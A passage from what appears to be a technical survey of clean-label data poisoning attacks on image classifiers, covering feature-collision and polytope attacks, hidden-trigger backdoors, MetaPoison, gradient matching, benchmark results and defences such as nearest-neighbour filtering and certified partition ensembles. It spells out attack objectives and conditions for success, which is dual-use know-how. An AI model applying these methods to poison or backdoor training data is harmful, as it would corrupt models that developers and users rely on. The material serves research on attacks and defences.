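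When the victims fine-tuned all their layers, Convex Polytope almost always failed. Zhu and colleagues then applied the objective at several layers of each surrogate, so that the poisons surrounded the target in the intermediate layers as well as the last. This raised the success rate above 60% against every victim whose architecture was among the surrogates. The rate remained low against GoogLeNet, whose architecture differs most from those of the surrogates.

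The theorem covers only linear classifiers, so it does not apply to the multi-layer attack, where the layers that follow an intermediate layer are not linear. A target inside the hull at one depth may be outside it at the next, and fine-tuning can also change all the hulls. The multi-layer attack is a heuristic that works fairly often, but it lacks the guarantee that the frozen-feature attack has when its conditions hold.

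### Aiming for the centre

Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, identified two problems with Convex Polytope. First, it is slow. Making five poisons took about 17 hours on a graphics processor, and about 15 of those hours went into finding the weights. Second, the loss is zero once the target is inside the hull, so the optimiser does not move it further in. The target tends to stay near the edge, where a small difference between the surrogate's feature space and the victim's can put it outside.

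Bullseye Polytope solves both problems by setting every weight to 1/k. The attacker then only has to find poisons that minimise

Σᵢ ‖φᵢ(t) − (1/k) Σⱼ φᵢ(p_j)‖² / ‖φᵢ(t)‖².

Bullseye Polytope places the average of the poisons' feature vectors on the target, so it does not have to search for weights as Convex Polytope does. For ten poisons and 800 steps, Bullseye Polytope took seven minutes and Convex Polytope took 603 minutes. Bullseye Polytope also succeeded slightly more often, in 57.75% of attacks compared with 51.25%.

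When dropout is on, fixing the weights makes the loss vary more from step to step, because the algorithm can no longer adjust them to each random version of the network. Aghakhani and colleagues reduced this noise by averaging each poison's features over three random versions. The attack's success rate was then 7.44 percentage points higher than Convex Polytope's with frozen features and 26.75 points higher with end-to-end fine-tuning. Without the averaging, the end-to-end gain was 18.25 points.

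Some of these gains may come from Bullseye Polytope's speed. The 7.44-point figure is an average over the whole run, so a method that improves sooner also scores higher. In the end-to-end test, both attacks stopped after 1,500 steps, whereas Zhu and colleagues had allowed up to 4,000. When the surrogates and the victim's feature extractor shared no training images, both methods succeeded in only 20–25% of attacks, and Bullseye Polytope had almost no advantage.

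To test whether centring the target helps, Aghakhani and colleagues tried nine other sets of fixed weights. More even weights generally made the attack succeed more often, especially against unfamiliar network designs. They measured evenness by entropy, which for five poisons is at most log₂ 5, or about 2.32. Convex Polytope's weights had an average entropy of about 1.70, roughly equivalent to three equally weighted poisons instead of five.

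Their results also show how often the conditions of the theorem fail. With five poisons and frozen features, the victim models assigned the base label to only 84% of the poisons. Most failed attacks involved clean images from the target's own class that were close to the target in the victim's feature space, and these images often left some of the poisons on the wrong side of the decision boundary too. The success rate rose from 28% with three poisons to 57.75% with ten. Raising the limit on pixel changes above 0.05 made little difference.

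### A slip about feature collision

Zhu and colleagues describe their ensemble version of feature collision as a special case of Convex Polytope with every weight fixed at 1/k. That special case is actually Bullseye Polytope. Fixing the weights constrains only the average of the poisons, whereas feature collision requires each poison to be close to the target. If ū is the average of the poisons' feature vectors, the two are related by

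(1/k) Σⱼ ‖u_j − v‖² = ‖ū − v‖² + (1/k) Σⱼ ‖u_j − ū‖².

The left-hand side is the feature-collision loss, averaged over the poisons. The first term on the right is the Bullseye loss, and the second measures the poisons' spread around their average. Feature collision penalises both. If two poisons lie 5 units from the target on opposite sides, the Bullseye loss is zero but the average feature-collision loss is 25.

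Zhu and colleagues were right that their condition is looser than feature collision. The equation also shows that the poisons in polytope attacks can stay spread out, so each one can keep more of its base's own features.

### Colliding with a hidden trigger

The attacks so far change the predicted label of one chosen image. Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, used the same collision to build a backdoor that works on many images. An ordinary backdoor attack puts a visible trigger patch in the training data, usually on mislabelled images. Saha and colleagues instead made correctly labelled poisons that collide with patched images left out of the training data.

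Suppose the attacker wants patched photographs of a coffee pot to receive the label "dog". They paste the patch onto a coffee-pot image to get s̃, then look for an image z that minimises

‖φ(z) − φ(s̃)‖², with every pixel value of z within 16 of a dog image b.

When the victim trains on z with the label "dog", the decision boundary moves, and patched coffee pots also fall on the dog side. Goldblum and colleagues therefore describe the method as an adaptation of feature collision.

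A single z would work only for one coffee pot with the patch in one place. Saha and colleagues therefore optimised many poisons together. At each step, they drew new coffee-pot images, put the patch in random places, paired each poison with a patched image nearby in feature space, and moved the poison closer to that image.

The hidden-trigger attack was tested on ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, using an AlexNet with frozen features and adding 100 poisons to 800 clean images of the base class. The patch covered less than 2% of the image. Accuracy on patched images was 98.7% for a clean classifier and 43.7% for the poisoned one, which still scored 98.2% on clean images. Hiding the trigger weakened the attack only slightly in this test, since an ordinary backdoor with visible patches and wrong labels reduced accuracy on patched images to 42.4%.

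Like other collision attacks, this one weakens when the victim retrains more of the network. In a separate test, Saha and colleagues made the poisons collide in an earlier layer. Accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the final layer, and rose to 64.6% when the victim retrained all three later layers from random values.

*Megatron* (2024) applies nearly the same objective to vision transformers, a newer type of image network. *Checkerboard* (2026) shows that a clean-label backdoor does not need a feature collision. It computes its trigger from a formula, without a surrogate or any optimisation, and outperforms earlier clean-label backdoors that limit how much each image changes.

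### Simulating a few steps of training

When the victim trains from scratch, the attacker has no finished feature extractor in which to arrange a collision. In *MetaPoison*, Huang, Geiping and colleagues (2020) returned to the two-level problem that feature collision had avoided. They simulated a short period of the victim's training and calculated how changing the poisons would affect the attack loss at the end of that period.

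Let P be the poisons, θ₀ the current weights of a surrogate, α the victim's learning rate and ρ the attacker's step size. The method simulates two training steps and then updates the poisons:

1. θ₁ = θ₀ − α∇_θL_train(θ₀; P)
2. θ₂ = θ₁ − α∇_θL_train(θ₁; P)
3. P ← P − ρ∇_P L_attack(θ₂)

Researchers call this unrolling because the last gradient runs backwards through both training steps. Zügner and Günnemann had already poisoned graphs using gradients computed through training.

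Huang and colleagues simulated only two training steps, although real training takes many thousands. They argue that most of the useful gradient comes from the first few steps, while longer simulations accumulate numerical errors and fit the poisons too closely to one training run. The attacker cannot know the victim's random starting weights or the order of the data, so the poisons must work for many possible runs. Huang and colleagues therefore averaged the attack loss over 24 surrogates at different stages of training. They trained each surrogate a little further between updates to the poisons and restarted it from new random weights when it reached the end of training.

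MetaPoison first compares its method with Poison Frogs under end-to-end fine-tuning. Its method reached 100% success with about 25 poisons among 50,000 training images and did not need an overlay, whereas feature collision failed without one. In feature space, the poisons did not collide with the target or even lie among the images of the target's class, but fine-tuning still moved the target across the boundary. A collision is therefore not the only way to achieve this effect.

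MetaPoison also worked when the victims trained from scratch. With poisons making up 1% of CIFAR-10, it succeeded in 40–90% of attempts, depending on the network and the pair of classes. Feature collision scored 0% in the same setting, whatever the number of poisons. With poisons making up 0.5% of the data, MetaPoison succeeded a little over 15% of the time against Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that hides its network and training method.

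Because the attacker can choose any attack loss, poisons do not have to come from the class the attacker wants the target to receive. In one test, Huang and colleagues altered images of birds to make the network misclassify another bird, without choosing which wrong label it would get. The attack succeeded every time, but it required 10% of the training data to be poisoned.

More recent work has extended unrolling to whole training runs. In *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) compute the exact gradient of a model's final behaviour with respect to its training data. Storing every intermediate state of the model would take too much memory, so their algorithm stores a few and recreates the others by rerunning parts of the training. They also had to modify the training procedure, because the gradients of ordinary training were often infinite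 or useless. Their indiscriminate attack reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 92% to 78%, whereas the best earlier attack reduced it only to 91%. The method removes much of the computational obstacle to solving the two-level problem directly, but they did not test it on targeted clean-label poisoning.

### Matching the target's gradient

In *Witches' Brew*, Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) found a way to influence training that takes less computation. A clean-label attacker cannot add a mislabelled copy of the target to the training data, but can make poisons whose combined gradient points in the same direction as the gradient of that copy.

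Let g be the gradient the victim follows in one training step. For a small learning rate α, the attack loss after the step is approximately

L_attack(θ − αg) ≈ L_attack(θ) − α g · ∇L_attack(θ).

The step reduces the attack loss whenever the dot product is positive. The size of a gradient varies greatly over the course of training, so Geiping and colleagues matched only its direction. If g_P is the sum of the poisons' gradients and g_t the gradient of the target with the base label, they minimised

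1 − (g_t · g_P)/(‖g_t‖ ‖g_P‖).

This is zero when the two gradients point in the same direction. Computing it requires one trained surrogate and the poisons, but not the rest of the training data or any simulated training steps.

Gradient matching also helps to explain when feature collision works. With the usual training loss, the gradient for the final-layer weights w_c of class c is

(q_c(x) − y_c) φ(x),

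where q_c is the predicted probability of class c, and y_c is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. If a poison has exactly the same φ as the target, it also gets the same predictions. Its gradient in the final layer is then identical to that of the target with the base label. With frozen features, only the final layer trains, so nothing else matters. In earlier layers, the two images can have quite different gradients, and a collision does not control those. Gradient matching covers all the layers.

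Geiping and colleagues prove that if the gradients stay aligned throughout training and the victim's steps are small enough, the attack loss falls at every step. However, the attacker can ensure alignment only for the surrogate's weights, not for all the weights the victim's network will have during training. In a test on ResNet-18, a common 18-layer network, the alignment still stayed positive on average throughout training, whereas it was negative without poisons.

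Victims often crop, shift and flip their training images at random, which can disrupt the poisons. In one CIFAR-10 test, the attack succeeded every time without such changes but only 32.5% of the time with them. When Geiping and colleagues applied the same kinds of random changes while making the poisons, the success rate rose to 91.25%.

They also swapped different objectives into their own attack and tested them on victims that trained from scratch, with poisons making up 1% of CIFAR-10. MetaPoison ran in its own original form:

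| Objective | Six-layer network, pixel limit 32/255 | ResNet-18, pixel limit 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

Collisions can therefore survive training from scratch in a small network, but they almost always failed in the deeper one. The small network also had the looser pixel limit, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from depth. Each figure comes from ten targets, with eight victim networks trained per target.

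The reduced computation made it possible to attack ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. Geiping and colleagues changed 0.05% of these images by at most 8/255 per pixel value, and a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on the altered dataset gave the target the chosen label 80% of the time. They made the poisons in less than four hours on a graphics processor, and estimate that MetaPoison would have needed more than 500 days.

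Attack success can vary widely between targets even when the average is high. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used gradient matching to try to give each of 100 CIFAR-10 airplanes every possible wrong label. Success averaged 78.94% across the 900 combinations of image and label. The attack worked on all eight victim networks in 58.67% of combinations, but worked less than 40% of the time in 17.44%.

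Xu and colleagues could predict much of this variation without running any attack. They trained clean networks from many random starting points and recorded how often each one classified an image correctly during training. Images with unstable predictions were usually easy to poison, with an average success rate of 93.83%. For images that the networks classified consistently, the average rate fell as low as 47.28% for some classes. Shafahi and colleagues' greater success with unusual airplanes fits the same pattern, although only their attack relied on collisions.

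## How well do the image attacks hold up in common tests and against defences?

Published success rates for the image attacks are hard to compare because each research group chose its own networks, images and limits on pixel changes. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore re-created four attacks in one test system and varied the attacks' set-ups one feature at a time. They ran 100 trials per setting, each using one of ten pre-trained networks and a random target, base class and set of base images. The original feature-collision experiments used 30 trials and the Convex Polytope experiments used 50, always with the same pre-trained networks.

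### One change at a time

The starting point for feature collision was Shafahi and colleagues' attack on end-to-end fine-tuning of a small AlexNet. It used 50 poisons with a 30% overlay of the target and succeeded in 92% of trials. In the Convex Polytope attack, the attacker makes five poisons against a ResNet-18 with frozen features.

| Change to the set-up | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
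|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 92% | 88% |
| Data augmentation and SGD | 51% | 12% |
| Pre-training on a different dataset | 16% | 100% |
| Pixel changes of at most 8/255 | 7% | 80% |
| Target flipped left to right | 7% | 40% |
| ResNet-18 as the victim | 4% | 88% (same as baseline) |
| Victim's design unknown to the attacker | 4% | 16% |

The standard error of these figures is up to five percentage points, so small differences mean little.

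Schwarzschild and colleagues conclude that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual way to train image networks, makes them much harder to poison. Their figures support this only for Convex Polytope, whose success rate fell from 37% to 12% when they replaced the Adam optimiser with SGD and kept data augmentation (training on randomly cropped and flipped copies of the images). Feature collision succeeded 42% of the time with Adam and 51% with SGD, so its fall from 92% comes from the augmentation or from the normalisation of pixel values that they added at the same time. One likely reason for the fall is that the network became better at its task. The plain AlexNet classified only 74% of test images correctly, compared with 86% after augmentation and SGD. A better network leaves fewer images near a decision boundary, where targets are easiest to poison.

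Feature collision's fall to 16% is harder to interpret, because two things changed at once. In the baseline, the victim fine-tunes on the same images the network was pre-trained on, which is not how people normally use transfer learning. Schwarzschild and colleagues therefore tried networks pre-trained on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 other classes, but they also replaced the AlexNet with a ResNet-18. That replacement alone reduces feature collision's success rate to 4%, so the larger network probably explains most of the fall. Transfer between datasets may even help the attacker, since Convex Polytope was tested on a ResNet-18 throughout and its success rate rose to 100% with the CIFAR-100 networks.

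The 8/255 limit removes most of the overlay that the attack needs. The baseline poisons were not very clean. In one example from Schwarzschild and colleagues, the attack made a picture of a cat unrecognisable.

Flipping the target tests whether the attacker needs the exact image that the classifier will see. The poisons collide with one point in feature space, and the mirror image lies elsewhere. The baseline network was not trained on flipped images, so the mirror image was probably further away than it would be in most modern networks. But photographs of the same car always differ, so Aghakhani and colleagues centred their poisons on the average features of several photographs of the car. Using five views instead of one raised success on unseen views by more than 16 percentage points, to about 50%, without extra poisons.

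The last two drops in success have the same cause. In the black-box test, the attacker makes poisons on the AlexNet and the victim uses a ResNet-18. The attack succeeded 4% of the time, and no more often when the attacker knew the victim would use a ResNet-18. Feature collision therefore fails against this network under end-to-end fine-tuning even when the attacker knows the design. A deeper network can more easily learn to separate 50 altered frogs from one airplane, which matches what Geiping and colleagues found for training from scratch. Convex Polytope did work on a ResNet-18, so its drop from 88% to 16% does show how much the attack suffers when the attacker doesn't know the design.

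The percentage of poisoned data, the usual measure of an attacker's budget, proved a poor basis for comparing attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues kept it at 1% while increasing the training set from 500 images to 50,000. Feature collision's success rate rose from 46% to 78%, while Convex Polytope's fell from 100% to 26%, so a researcher could make either attack look better by choosing the size of the dataset.

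### The common benchmark

Schwarzschild and colleagues then set the same rules for all attacks. No pixel value may change by more than 8/255, and every attack is tested on the same random pairs of targets and bases. In the frozen-feature test on CIFAR-10, the victim trains a final layer on 2,500 images, of which 25 are poisons. The network was pretrained on CIFAR-100, so it has not already been trained on these images. The attacker has a ResNet-18. The victim uses the same network in the white-box test and one of two other architectures in the black-box test. For training from scratch, the attacker may alter 500 of the 50,000 images, and the score is an average over three architectures.

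The second dataset is TinyImageNet, which has 100,000 small training images in 200 classes. The attacker may alter 250 of them.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, frozen, white-box | CIFAR-10, frozen, black-box | CIFAR-10, from scratch | TinyImageNet, frozen, white-box | TinyImageNet, frozen, black-box | TinyImageNet, from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% (disputed) | 4% |
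| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Witches' Brew | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

An attacker with an exact copy of a frozen network can still do very well. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 85% of trials on CIFAR-10 and in all of them on TinyImageNet. But when Aghakhani and colleagues tested the published CIFAR-10 poisons against another ResNet-18 with different weights, success fell from 85% to 10%. Their own attacks on unfamiliar networks had worked much better, but they had allowed pixel changes about three times as large and built those poisons on up to 18 surrogate networks, while the benchmark gives the attacker only one.

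The collision attacks almost always fail on CIFAR-10 when the model is trained from scratch. Witches' Brew, which matches gradients instead of features, averaged 26% success, ranging from 45% on a ResNet-18 to 8% on a VGG11, an older design. On TinyImageNet, Bullseye Polytope did better than Witches' Brew. But with only 25 trials, the standard error is about ten points, so the order could easily be due to chance.

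The published figures do not all agree. On the project site of Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, feature collision scores 32.0% in the black-box test on TinyImageNet, whereas the paper has 2.0% both in its main results and in its appendix. The lower figure is more plausible, because no other attack exceeds 10.5% in that test, but nobody appears to have settled the matter by rerunning it. For frozen features on CIFAR-10, the paper disagrees with itself:

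| Attack and test | Main results | Appendix |
|---|---|---|
| Feature collision, white-box | 22% | 16% |
| Feature collision, black-box | 7% | 3.5% |
| Convex Polytope, white-box | 33% | 24% |
| Convex Polytope, black-box | 7% | 4.5% |

The main results match the project site and another experiment in the appendix. When Aghakhani and colleagues retested the published poisons, feature collision scored 7% on each of the two black-box networks, which also supports the higher figures. The ranking of the attacks is the same whichever figures are used.

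In a more recent comparison, Han and colleagues found stronger attacks. They gave the attacker 500 poisons in the full CIFAR-10 training set and ran 20 trials per setting. Bullseye Polytope succeeded in 95–100% of trials against frozen features, and gradient matching succeeded in 75–100% against a ResNet-18 trained from scratch. Feature collision succeeded far less often. Xu and colleagues argue that researchers should report success on the hardest targets instead of averaging over random ones. Against a VGG-13 trained from scratch, gradient matching succeeded in 9–22% of attacks on images that clean networks classify reliably and in every attack on the images they classify least reliably. Their method of predicting a target's difficulty did not work on TinyImageNet, which they attribute to the small number of images per class.

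### How many poisons an attacker can place

The benchmark's budget of 25 poisons favours the polytope attacks. Schwarzschild and colleagues repeated the white-box test on CIFAR-10 with more poisons and kept the size of the training set fixed:

| Poisons among 2,500 images | Feature collision | Convex Polytope |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22% | 33% |
| 50 | 23% | 24% |
| 100 | 59% | 38% |
| 250 | 93% | 49% |

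With 250 poisons, feature collision is clearly the better attack. A likely reason is that it moves every poison towards the target, so the poisons eventually outnumber the clean images there. Convex Polytope only requires the target to lie somewhere among the poisons, and many of them may contribute little. On TinyImageNet, where the attacker also had 250 poisons, feature collision scored 49% and Convex Polytope 14%, which fits this explanation.

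With 250 poisons, making them on several networks at once also raised feature collision's black-box success from 17% to 69%, compared with 37% for Convex Polytope under the same conditions. Zhu and colleagues' earlier comparison favoured Convex Polytope but used only five poisons.

However, each class has only 250 images in this test, so an attacker with 250 poisons has altered the entire base class. To estimate how much of a class one attacker might realistically control, Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google Images for each of the ten CIFAR-10 class names. The largest single source supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results. They also point out that in a dataset with 1,000 classes, an attacker who controls 10% of one class controls only 0.01% of the data. Han and colleagues cite a demonstration that an attacker could have taken over 0.01% of LAION-400M, a large collection of web images,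 by buying expired domains.

Most tests assume a large poisoning budget. Xu and colleagues reduced the budget for gradient matching from 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images to 0.1%, or 50 images. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 66% on the easiest dog targets and from 96% to 26% on the hardest.

### Removing images that disagree with their neighbours

A successful collision is detectable in feature space because it places an image labelled "frog" among images of airplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) used this to filter training data in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training image, the defender finds the k images with the nearest feature vectors and keeps the image only if no other label is more common among them than its own.

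The choice of k matters because poisons are also each other's neighbours. Suppose five poison frogs surround an airplane. With k = 3, a poison's three nearest neighbours could all be other poisons, and the filter would keep it. With k = 10, at most four neighbours can be poisons, so at least six are clean images, normally airplanes, and the filter removes the poison. In general, k is large enough if it is more than twice the number of poisons. The defender does not know that number, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the number of images per class. Much larger values include too many neighbours from other classes, so the filter removes too many clean images.

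The tests used only sets of poisons that had already succeeded against an undefended victim. The filter removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons along with 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons along with 4.3% of the clean images. None of these attacks succeeded afterwards. A simpler filter, which removes the images farthest from the centre of their class, caught only 395 of the 800 feature-collision poisons. In both tests, the defender measured distances with a network trained on clean data, which a victim who trains from scratch on suspect data does not have at the start.

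The filter fails when clean neighbours are scarce. Peri and colleagues found that it became less reliable when the target's class had fewer than about 70% as many images as the other classes, though duplicating that class's images restored its performance. Aghakhani and colleagues tested the filter against Bullseye Polytope with 500 training images, 50 per class. With k = 8, it reduced the attack's success from 42.5% to 1.25% when there were five poisons, but only from 57.75% to 31.25% when there were ten. Raising k to 22 stopped the ten poisons too, but also removed about 21 clean images. When the poisons outnumbered the training images of the target's class, most of them passed the filter.

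The nearest-neighbour defence is also weaker when the target belongs to none of the training classes. Aghakhani and colleagues tried to get photographs of flowers classified as ships. The training data contains no cluster of flowers to outvote the poisons, and with k = 50 the attack still succeeded 66% of the time. Stopping it completely required a k above 150. The class-centre filter did even worse against large numbers of poisons, which shift the centre towards themselves. Against 25 poisons, removing 40% of the training data only reduced the attack's success from 75% to 70%.

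### Dropping isolated images during training

Gradient-matching poisons need not lie among the target's class, so a filter that looks for misplaced images should find few of them. In *Not All Poisons are Created Equal*, Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman (2022) approached the problem through gradients instead. They searched for the smallest group of poisons that could make an attack succeed on its own. This group was about 8% of the gradient-matching poisons when the victim trained from scratch, and about 90% of the Bullseye Polytope poisons when the victim's features were frozen.

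They attribute the difference to the number of values a poison has to match. The gradient of a whole network has millions of entries, far more than the gradient of a final layer, and few base images can be made to match it with only small pixel changes. The poisons that do match the target's gradient move away from their own class during training. Each starts from a different base image and takes a different path, so for a while they resemble neither their class nor each other.

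The defence, EPIC, removes such isolated images. At intervals during training, it picks a set of representative images in each class and assigns every other image to the representative with the most similar gradient. It then drops any representative with no other images assigned to it. Yang and colleagues show that simpler rules, such as dropping the images with the highest loss, remove more clean images and miss many effective poisons.

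### The defences compared

Han and colleagues compared several defences in 2026, including their own, SAGE. SAGE starts with 22 training images that an expert has inspected, two clean ones from each CIFAR-10 class and two poisons. It uses a network trained on CIFAR-100 to measure how similar every other training image is to each of these 22. It then scores each image by averaging the labels of the 22, counting "poison" as 1 and "clean" as 0 and giving more weight to more similar images. SAGE removes any image that scores at least 0.5.

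The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, each pixel changed by at most 16/255. The first two attacks were tested on a victim model with frozen features, and gradient matching was tested on one trained from scratch.

| Defence | Feature collision succeeds | Bullseye Polytope succeeds | Gradient matching succeeds | Images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 100% | 95% | 0 |
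| SAGE | 0% | 0% | 5% | 769–897 |
| Deep k-NN | 10% | 0% | 10% | 225–363 |
| EPIC | 0% | 15% | 5% | 9,190–20,174 |
| Meta-Sift | 25% | 35% | 40% | 1,000 |
| Confusion Training | 5% | 70% | 15% | not reported |

Meta-Sift ranks images by how likely they are to be clean. Confusion Training adds randomly mislabelled clean images, so that the network can no longer fit the clean data but still fits the poisons.

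SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisons on average in every CIFAR-10 setting. EPIC was about as effective against gradient matching but discarded 40% of the training set. Deep k-NN did well for such a simple method, even though it found only 39 of the 500 gradient-matching poisons. Its success is less surprising if only about 40 of them (8%) were responsible for the attack's effect. It also found only 85 of the 500 feature-collision poisons, far fewer than in Peri and colleagues' test. But three quarters of these attacks failed even without a defence, and the filter can't detect a poison whose features stay within its own class.

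The effect of the defences on accuracy is less clear. With gradient matching, accuracy fell from 94.9% without a defence to about 90% with either SAGE or Deep k-NN. Removing 225 of 50,000 images is very unlikely to lower accuracy by five points, so the defended and undefended networks probably differed in some other way as well.

SAGE also depends on someone finding two poisons first, and Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed more than 86% of this kind of poison. They have not tested SAGE against what they consider its most direct threat, an attacker who knows about it and makes the poisons less alike. On TinyImageNet, SAGE found only about half of the poisons, though this was enough to reduce Bullseye Polytope's success rate from 30% to 10%.

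*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) presents a statistical test with a proven limit on how often it misses effective poisoning attacks. In experiments with 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, the test missed fewer of the effective Witches' Brew attacks on CIFAR-10 than this limit allows.

### Augmentation, noise and robust training

Some defences keep all the images and change how the victim trains. Random crops and flips, for example, add almost no computation, but Geiping and colleagues' results show that they are a poor defence against an attacker who expects them.

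Another defence limits the influence of each image. DP-SGD, a training method from privacy research, shortens any image's gradient that exceeds a set length and adds random noise to the total. According to *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020), this forces a targeted attacker to use more poisons, but it did little against a strong indiscriminate attack.

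Adversarial training makes collisions harder to produce. Peri and colleagues found that it stopped 98.6% of Convex Polytope attacks that had worked on ordinary networks. However, it also lowered average accuracy from 94% to 85%, a large loss for a victim who only needs protection from poisoning.

### Guarantees from separate partitions

All these results concern particular attacks, and a new attack might do better. Certified defences instead prove that no attack within a given budget can change a prediction. In Deep Partition Aggregation, a fixed rule divides the training data into partitions, the victim trains one classifier on each, and the classifiers vote. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) describes the version for altered labels, where one changed label can affect only one classifier. The same reasoning covers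 an image that an attacker adds, if the rule assigns each image independently of the others. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) uses this condition to extend the method to graphs.

Suppose the winning class has n₁ votes and the runner-up n₂. At worst, each affected classifier switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which reduces the lead by two. The prediction is therefore safe as long as the number of affected classifiers is less than

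(n₁ − n₂)/2.

If the vote is 35 to 11, the prediction stays the same even if 11 affected classifiers switch to the runner-up, which makes the vote 24 to 22. Altering an existing image can affect two classifiers, because the rule may assign the altered version to a different partition.

The guarantee requires training each classifier on little data, which lowers its accuracy. With 20 partitions, each CIFAR-10 classifier trains on 2,500 images. Schwarzschild and colleagues found that a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on that many images reached only 60% accuracy. Even a unanimous vote of 20 classifiers protects against no more than nine affected ones, while the benchmark allows 500 poisons. Even if each poison affected at most one classifier, a guarantee against all 500 would require a lead of more than 1,000 votes, and so more than 1,000 classifiers with fewer than 50 images each. An attack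 with 500 poisons might still fail against 20 classifiers, but the certificate could not guarantee that.

Other certificates do not need partitions. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) bounds the effect of poisoning on the training process and suggests combining these bounds with voting. *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) presents the first general method for deciding exactly whether an attack within a given budget could succeed against unmodified training.

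### Use outside the laboratory

The best-known practical use of the collision objective is *Nightshade* (2023), in which Shan, Ding and colleagues proposed that artists and publishers alter their images before posting them, to deter companies from training image generators on them without permission. To make a generator draw cats when a user asks for dogs, Nightshade takes a photograph of a dog with a matching caption and searches for a small change δ that minimises ‖F(x + δ) − F(x_a)‖² + α max(‖δ‖ − p, 0). Here F is the generator's image feature extractor, x is the dog photograph, x_a is a generated picture of a cat, and ‖δ‖ measures how different the altered photograph looks to a person. The first term is the feature distance from Poison Frogs, and the second penalises the change only when ‖δ‖ exceeds the limit p. Shan and colleagues say that clean-label poisoning inspired this step, but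 Nightshade aims to affect every prompt about dogs instead of one target image. About 50 poisons changed what the generators drew in 70–80% of cases, and 200 did so in more than 84%. These small numbers were enough, even though the models had been trained on hundreds of millions of images, because only a small fraction of those images show any one subject. The researchers poisoned and tested these models themselves, so the results do not show whether the tool has harmed a commercial generator.

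## What does feature collision assume about its inputs?

Feature collision works best on images when the victim freezes the network and the attacker has a copy of it. Some of this success depends on convenient properties of images. The objective, ‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖², and the algorithm that minimises it rest on six assumptions:

1. The features are differentiable in the input, so the attacker can compute how a small change to any pixel value would affect them.
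2. Every small step leads to another valid input.
3. Many tiny changes to the input can add up to a large move in feature space.
4. An input that is close to the base by the chosen norm looks the same to a person and keeps its label.
5. The target's features stay the same while the attacker alters the poison.
6. The feature extractor is fixed, or the attacker can predict it.

The attack cannot work without some of these, while others only make it easier to carry out.

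### Gradients save computation

Each forward step uses the gradient of the feature distance, which is

∇‖φ(x) − φ(t)‖² = 2J(x)ᵀ(φ(x) − φ(t)).

J(x) is a table with a row for each feature and a column for each pixel value. Each entry is the rate at which one feature changes as one pixel value changes. The software used to train a network differentiates with respect to the weights, and it can also differentiate with respect to the input. One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give the gradient for all pixel values.

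An attacker can search for effective image changes without gradients. One way is to change one pixel value at a time and rerun the network to see the effect, but InceptionV3 takes images of 299 by 299 pixels in three colours, so each step would need 268,203 extra runs. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (Bu, Duan and colleagues, 2019) presents a better method for evasion attacks. It tests altered images, uses only the network's class probabilities to identify promising kinds of change, and narrows the search to those. It succeeded in nearly 100% of attacks on handwritten digits and ImageNet photographs, about as often as the best-known gradient methods.

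Their search had to change only one prediction, whereas a collision has to match hundreds or thousands of features. The attack does not strictly need gradients, but without them it would probably take many more trials.

### Pixels are discrete too

Discreteness alone does not explain why feature collision works on images but does not transfer directly to graphs, because digital images are also discrete. Each pixel value is one of 256 whole-number levels, and the optimiser's steps almost always land between levels, yet collisions still work on images.

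The levels are ordered and close together, which helps the attacker. Rounding to the nearest level moves a value by at most half a level, or about 0.2% of the full range. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) explains that when a network has to choose an integer, the order lets it compute a single real number and round it, instead of computing a separate score for every option. Because the rounded result stays close to that number, training can ignore the rounding when it computes gradients. An edge has only two values, so rounding can move it by as much as half of its full range.

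In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), Carlini and Wagner used the same approach for an evasion attack. They treated pixel values as real numbers, optimised them and rounded the result. They report that rounding makes the altered image slightly less effective. When that mattered, they restored the attack by searching nearby valid images, changing one pixel value at a time, and this search never failed.

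Bu and colleagues found a much larger effect. They ran 20 published tools for making or finding adversarial images, and rounding reduced the success of 14 of them. The success rate of Carlini and Wagner's attack fell from 100% to 10%, which suggests that the test did not include their repair step. The attack searches for the smallest change that produces the wrong label, so the altered image is only just across the decision boundary, and rounding can easily push it back. Carlini and Wagner had noted that rounding rarely affects a cruder attack that changes each pixel value by 10% of its range.

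An attacker can also avoid rounding losses by using whole levels from the start. Three of the tools Bu and colleagues tested could take steps of controlled size and lost nothing to rounding. Bu and colleagues' own search also considers only whole levels.

The objection applies to Koh and Liang's poisoning attack, whose changes were too small to survive rounding. Feature collision usually allows changes of several pixel levels. It also only needs the target to be closer to the poison than the boundary is, so it does not have to push the poison just past a boundary. Small steps to valid inputs therefore help, but the attack can work with a fine grid of ordered values.

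### How tiny changes add up

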